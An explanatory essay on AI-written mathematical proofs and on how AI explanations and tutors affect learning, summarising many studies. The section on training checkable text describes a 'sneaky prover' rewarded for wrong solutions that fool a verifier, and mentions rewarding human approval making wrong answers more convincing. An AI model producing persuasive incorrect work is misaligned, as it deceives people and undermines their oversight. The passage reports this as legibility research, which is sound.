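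In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that OpenAI's papers pollute mathematics. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that proof is a social process in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem as people read, criticise, generalise and use it. That process depends on scarce human attention, and they think posting hundreds of unreadable proofs uses it up without adding to understanding.

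Lean weakens one part of this argument, because a theorem with a correct formal statement and a checked proof is true whether or not anyone has read the proof. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is correct, even though they find its written proof mostly incomprehensible. The rest of the argument holds up better, because people still have to agree that the formal statement is the right one, and they need to understand the idea behind a proof to apply it elsewhere. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all the results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. That is a reason to explain the proofs better rather than to wish nobody had found them.

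Unexplained formal proofs can be of little use even when they are correct. Avigad and colleagues describe a team that was formalising a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions when the company Math, Inc. produced its own AI-generated version. The team found that cleaning up the company's code was more work than starting again, so it discarded the code, though it still used AI for the new version. Formalising a proof by hand can help the author understand the theorem. Taylor thinks writing a proof to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding, because it forces the author to find the best way to state and prove the theorem.

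Explanation by experts is expensive. TheHigherGeometer describes a large AI company's offer of $5 million for mathematicians to read AI-generated papers, and calculates that this is about $7,000 per paper, or perhaps seven days at a consultant's rates. At seven days each, 722 papers would take about 20 years of full-time work. OpenAI has promised clearer papers and funding for workshops on understanding major AI results. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom already has human mathematicians write an explanation to go with each formal proof.

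### Training models to write checkable text

Developers could instead train models to write solutions that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with three models in repeated rounds:

1. A small "verifier" learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful prover" earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
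3. A "sneaky prover" earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the next round begins.

The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. As training went on, people with limited time to check solutions got better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding human approval had made wrong answers more convincing. Here the helpful prover was not rewarded for convincing errors, because its reward also depended on being right. But the method also produced a model that was skilled at deceiving people, which its developers would have to keep out of use.

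Training a prover to write for a small verifier can lower its accuracy, because training discourages methods that the verifier cannot follow. As a made-up example, suppose one method gives the right answer 90% of the time but the verifier accepts only half of its correct solutions, while a simpler method is right 70% of the time and the verifier accepts all of its correct solutions. The first method earns a reward on 45% of problems and the second on 70%, so training favours the second, and accuracy drops from 90% to 70%. Researchers call this kind of loss the legibility tax.

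*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the work between two models. A solver finds the answer by whatever method works best, and a translator learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. Training doesn't change the solver, so in the example it would stay at 90%. In the experiments, this approach improved legibility without reducing the system's accuracy. The paper also suggests that part of the original tax may have arisen because the earlier kind of prover did not reason before writing its proof.

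A translator could still write a clear argument that differs from the solver's, much as OpenAI's formal and written proofs diverged. To address this, the paper designs the game so that, in theory, its stable outcomes are translations that are both checkable and faithful to the original solution. The paper offers only qualitative evidence that the text became easier to follow, and it leaves larger tests with human readers to future work.

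## What AI explanations do to learning

Students read explanations so they can later do something on their own, such as pass an exam or repair a program. A correct explanation does not always help with that, and an explanation can do harm in three ways. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the rate of change of x² sin x.

- The explanation may be wrong. If the chatbot simply multiplies the rates of change of x² and sin x, it gets 2x cos x. The student learns an invalid rule and uses it in the exam.
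- The explanation may be right but replace the student's own work. The chatbot gives the correct answer, 2x sin x + x² cos x, and the student copies it into the homework and gets no practice.
- The explanation may leave the student feeling able to do something they can't do. They follow every line, but the next day they cannot find the rate of change of x³ cos x.

All of this can happen at once in a single conversation, and most trials of AI tutors measure only the overall effect. Smaller experiments are better at separating the causes.

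### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
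3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these, showing how each step causes the next.
4. They answered a question that required an understanding of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain a topic. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

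One reason may be that people confuse levels of explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) points out that people who understand what they can observe tend to assume they also understand the mechanism behind it. Anyone who has used a zip can picture the slider joining the teeth, but may not know what keeps the teeth locked. Technical writing is largely about mechanisms, so its readers are especially prone to this mistake.

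Rozenblit and Keil's participants overestimated their understanding before they had read any explanation, so the experiments don't show that explanations cause the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that AI will make it worse, because people may feel that they know whatever they can easily look up, or may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust its source. Either way, students can use the original procedure on themselves. If they close the chat and write out the steps from memory, they will soon find out which ones they are missing.

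### Lessons with errors in them

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer tested the effect of a wrong explanation by making two videos about force with the same pictures and narrator, each a little over two minutes long. One correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate. The other taught a common misconception, that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out. The researchers randomly assigned 149 trainee primary-school teachers, most of whom had dropped physics years earlier, to watch one of the videos.

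| Average | Wrong video, before | Wrong video, after | Correct video, before | Correct video, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ideas about force (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Misconceptions about force (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Belief that they had understood (1 strongest, 5 weakest) | | 1.66 | | 1.71 |

Each group learned what its video taught, and both felt equally sure they had understood. The researchers had expected the wrong video to be more convincing because it fits everyday experience, but the difference was far too small to support that. People wrote both scripts, so the study did not test AI explanations. It does suggest that beginners cannot tell a wrong lesson from a right one by how well they feel they understand it.

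Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The figures below come from Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university. The 177 participants worked through practice problems and could use an online textbook and a search engine. They could report a mistake by pressing a button under any chatbot reply, and earned a small bonus for doing so. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

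That is a huge difference, but the study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some people may also have noticed an error without reporting it. Learners solved the practice problems with the chatbot available, so their scores show that they used false information but not how long they kept believing it.

Many participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with something they already knew. Experts can sensibly save time this way, but beginners know too little for a conflict to arise. People who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors, while non-native English speakers and people who had rarely used chatbots reported fewer. Errors lowered scores most among women and people with little prior knowledge. Li suggests keeping chatbots out of the first lessons on a topic and using them when students revise.

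*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that seems to contradict this one. The 252 participants worked on twelve mathematics problems. The AI-written feedback was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for a third, while a fourth group got no feedback. People whose feedback was always wrong learned significantly more than people who got none, as did those whose feedback was always right. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain.

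The researchers think that people who always got wrong feedback noticed the problem and thought harder, since they spent longer on the task and reported more confusion. This is plausible for mathematics, where a learner can redo a calculation. It would also explain the poor result when half the feedback was wrong, because a tutor that is right half the time is harder to recognize as unreliable. But the published summary doesn't compare those two groups directly, and it contradicts itself about whether people found the wrong feedback more or less useful.

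Teachers sometimes deliberately give students faulty solutions to correct. Nagashima (2026) cites research in which students who did this understood the ideas more deeply than students who studied only correct solutions. Such exercises work because the student engages with the mistake, which most of Li's participants could not do because they did not know there was one.

### How often a real tutor is wrong

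Mistakes can do a lot of damage, as the planted errors show, but a good AI tutor may make very few. In a trial in British secondary schools, Google's LearnLM, a model tuned for teaching, drafted messages that expert tutors checked before pupils saw them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that the tutors found factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor corrected to 3. At that rate, a pupil who received 20 unchecked messages a day would see an error about once every 36 school days. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since the tutors could have missed some errors.

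Current models do school arithmetic easily, but they probably make more mistakes in less familiar material. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI-written feedback on university statistics exams. In one answer about people who owned dogs or cats, the model invented birds and fish, which a student would spot at once. In eight other pieces of feedback, it confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (small, medium, large), with nominal variables, whose categories don't (red, green, blue). The second mistake is worse because a student still learning the distinction has no reason to doubt the feedback and may choose the wrong statistical test for years.

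### Answers that replace practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. They practised mathematics with a textbook and notes, with a version of GPT-4 that worked like an ordinary chatbot, or with a version that gave hints and withheld the answer. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower than those students when they later took an exam on their own.

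The version of the chatbot that gave hints largely removed this harm, but students who used it learned only about as much as those who had just their books. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students with the ordinary chatbot used it as a "crutch". Most of them probably did, but GPT-4 also made many mistakes in mathematics, so wrong explanations may account for part of the loss.

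Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, tested programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). According to Engineer's Codex, 52 professional Python developers were given a task with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, and the other half had only web search and the library's documentation. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

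(The two results sound more alike than they are. Bastani and colleagues' 17% is a relative drop, while a fall from 67% to 50% is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score.)

The programmers with AI fell furthest behind on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), the skill they would need to check a model's code in future. Those who handed the whole task to the AI saved some time but learned less. With only 26 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The best estimate is 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), but anything from about 0.2 to 1.3 is compatible with the data. The study also covered only one session, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of working with Trio.

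How students use AI seems to matter more than whether they have it. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, taught 318 university students some Python or game theory and let 212 of them use GPT-4o while they studied and did an assignment. Everyone took the exam without it. According to the chat logs, 75 of the 212 mostly copied the model's answers and 38 did not use it. Both groups did about as well in the exam as students without access. Students who tried a problem before asking, questioned the model's answers or corrected its mistakes did better.

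However, nobody assigned students to copy or to check, and those who checked tended to know more beforehand, so some of their advantage would probably have appeared without AI. In game theory, where GPT-4o made more mistakes, 24 students showed they could find and correct them, which is itself a sign of understanding.

Other experiments found gains in tests that students took alone. *On the Effectiveness of Prompt-Moderated LLMs for Math Tutoring* (Steindl, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups of university students who had used an AI did better than the control group after losing access to it. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), some of the 334 students had an AI tutor alongside a textbook before an exam with prize money. They learned more than the rest without reading less. The prize may have discouraged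 copying, because copied answers would not have helped anyone win it.

### Feeling prepared

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) compared learning from a language model's summary with learning from web links in seven experiments with more than 10,000 people. Typically, participants used ChatGPT or Google to learn about a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had read summaries wrote sparser and less original advice, and other people were less willing to follow it. The likely reason is that people using links have to open pages, compare them and decide what matters, while people reading a summary can skip those steps.

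But the people who read summaries also reported that their knowledge was shallower, so they seem to have noticed the loss. These experiments are good evidence that a ready-made explanation can replace useful work, but they count slightly against the idea that readers mistake it for real understanding.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, measured both the feeling and the ability. Their 400 adults had all failed to write an equation for a fence around a field beside a river. They practised on three similar problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs none. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback, depending on their group:

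- the correct equation
- the equation with a general explanation and a diagram
- the same, plus two or three sentences by Gemini 3.5 Flash about the person's own mistake
- a conversation in which Gemini asked guiding questions and held back the answer

One participant in the last group began with x + 2y = 500, which leaves out a whole side. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be with no gate, and then whether the gate took up the entire side, and the participant worked out the rest. Conversations like this led participants to the right equation after 131 of 206 errors.

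On a test without the tutor, people who had answered the tutor's questions scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than people who had read explanations. The difference was only just statistically significant and appeared only on harder versions of the practice problems. The people who answered questions had also practised for about 13 minutes, compared with 7 for those who read explanations, who might have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems. Explaining people's own mistakes did not reliably raise scores more than giving a general explanation, and explaining the answer did not reliably raise them more than just showing it.

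Participants still rated the three kinds of feedback that explained something as more helpful than the bare answer, and felt better prepared for the test. At first sight this is the illusion of understanding. But that comparison includes the people who talked with the tutor, who felt the best prepared and did in fact score highest. The reported differences make it possible to take them out:

| People who read an explanation, compared with people who saw only the answer | Difference in standard deviations |
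|---|---|
| Rated the feedback more helpful | about 0.34 |
| Felt better prepared | about 0.16 |
| Scored higher on harder versions of the practice problems | about 0.11 |

Only the difference in helpfulness is too large to attribute to chance. People found explanations more helpful than their scores justified, but there is little evidence that explanations made them overestimate their abilities. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study similarly misjudged helpfulness when they rated a one-sided case for an answer as the most helpful kind of explanation.

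### Why trials of AI tutors disagree

Three large trials reported in 2026 reached very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) followed 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years, where pupils who had fallen behind in mathematics used Khan Academy's practice website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same course with and without an AI tutor, in a trial with 30 instructors at an American university.

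| Trial | Effect in standard deviations | Where a student from the exact middle would end up, if scores follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks (Google) | +0.26 | 60th percentile |
| Tennessee, per school year (Oreopoulos and Low) | +0.06 to +0.08 | 52nd or 53rd percentile |
| US university, final grades (Liu and colleagues) | −0.37 | 36th percentile |

For comparison, human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average.

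Teachers probably explain much of the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. In Sierra Leone, the teacher set the goals and wrote the opening questions for each lesson. Pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. About 69% of pupils used it for the full 12 hours Google had asked for, and many classes went longer. In Tennessee, pupils mostly had to open the chat and ask for help themselves. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains, which were about what Khan Academy achieves without AI, probably came from the practice.

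The control groups were also taught differently from each other. In Tennessee, they got small-group teaching and other practice software. In Sierra Leone, which is short of qualified teachers, they had ordinary lessons, so there was more room to improve. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the tests. With 48 classes, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49.

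Pupils in Sierra Leone who started ahead gained much more than those who started behind. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation by which a pupil started above the average. A pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below would gain about 0.06. Google suspects that weaker readers and pupils with little experience of computers got less out of the conversations.

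Neither tutor was supposed to give answers, so that cannot explain the gap between these two trials. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76.4%. The best evidence on whether giving answers matters is Bastani and colleagues' experiment, which kept the model and the exam the same and changed how the model helped. Giving hints prevented the loss, but Khanmigo shows that withholding answers achieves little if pupils don't talk to the tutor. Asher and colleagues' tutor avoided this problem by starting a conversation after every attempt. Khan Academy has moved in the same direction by making Khanmigo's chat open by default in January 2026 and later redesigning the site so that the tutor steps in during practice.

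It also matters whether students take the test without the tool. If Bastani and colleagues had looked only at practice problems, they would have reported a success. A company that measures how many exercises its users complete could easily make this mistake.

Liu and colleagues used final grades, which are harder to interpret than test scores. Grades often combine exams with homework, and an AI tutor might raise homework marks while students learn less, so the fall in grades would understate the harm. But instructors differ in how they teach and mark, and 30 instructors is not a large sample. The result is a reason not to assume that a tutor is harmless because a university has built it into a course, but it does not show which feature of the tutor was responsible.

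All three trials tested AI tutoring as a whole, including the teachers, the timetable, the practice problems and the novelty of the software. Their results therefore don't show how much the clarity or accuracy of the AI's explanations affected students' learning.

### Changing only the wording

The best evidence is on how wrong content affects learning, and it comes from the two physics videos and the experiments with planted errors. There is much less evidence on wording. None of these learning experiments isolated the effect of jargon, which would require giving students the same correct explanation in either plain or jargon-heavy words, then testing them without the explanation. Studies of reading effort suggest that dense text would slow students down, but students who read more slowly do not always learn less.

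The closest experiments concern the length of explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who learned a strategy alone with people who also read explanations of it. Other language models gave high ratings to long, well-organised explanations written by language models, but learners who read them did no better than those who worked alone. Short explanations by experts, which focused on the main decision rule, helped the learners who had started out stronger. These were exploratory comparisons between subgroups, so they need repeating. They do show the danger of using one model to grade another's teaching, because the ratings did not penalise needless complexity.

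Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, made a chatbot less wordy, and learners got better at noticing logical errors in its replies. The learners were no more likely to consult other sources, so the improvement probably came from reading the replies more closely. This is consistent with the advantage of the experts' short explanations, but it doesn't justify the clipped style of coding agents, which often omits context and definitions that beginners need.

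They also tried a chatbot that expressed doubt in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed, and some seem to have lost interest in it. A warning on every answer doesn't help students decide which ones to check, though it is accurate in the sense that any answer could be wrong.
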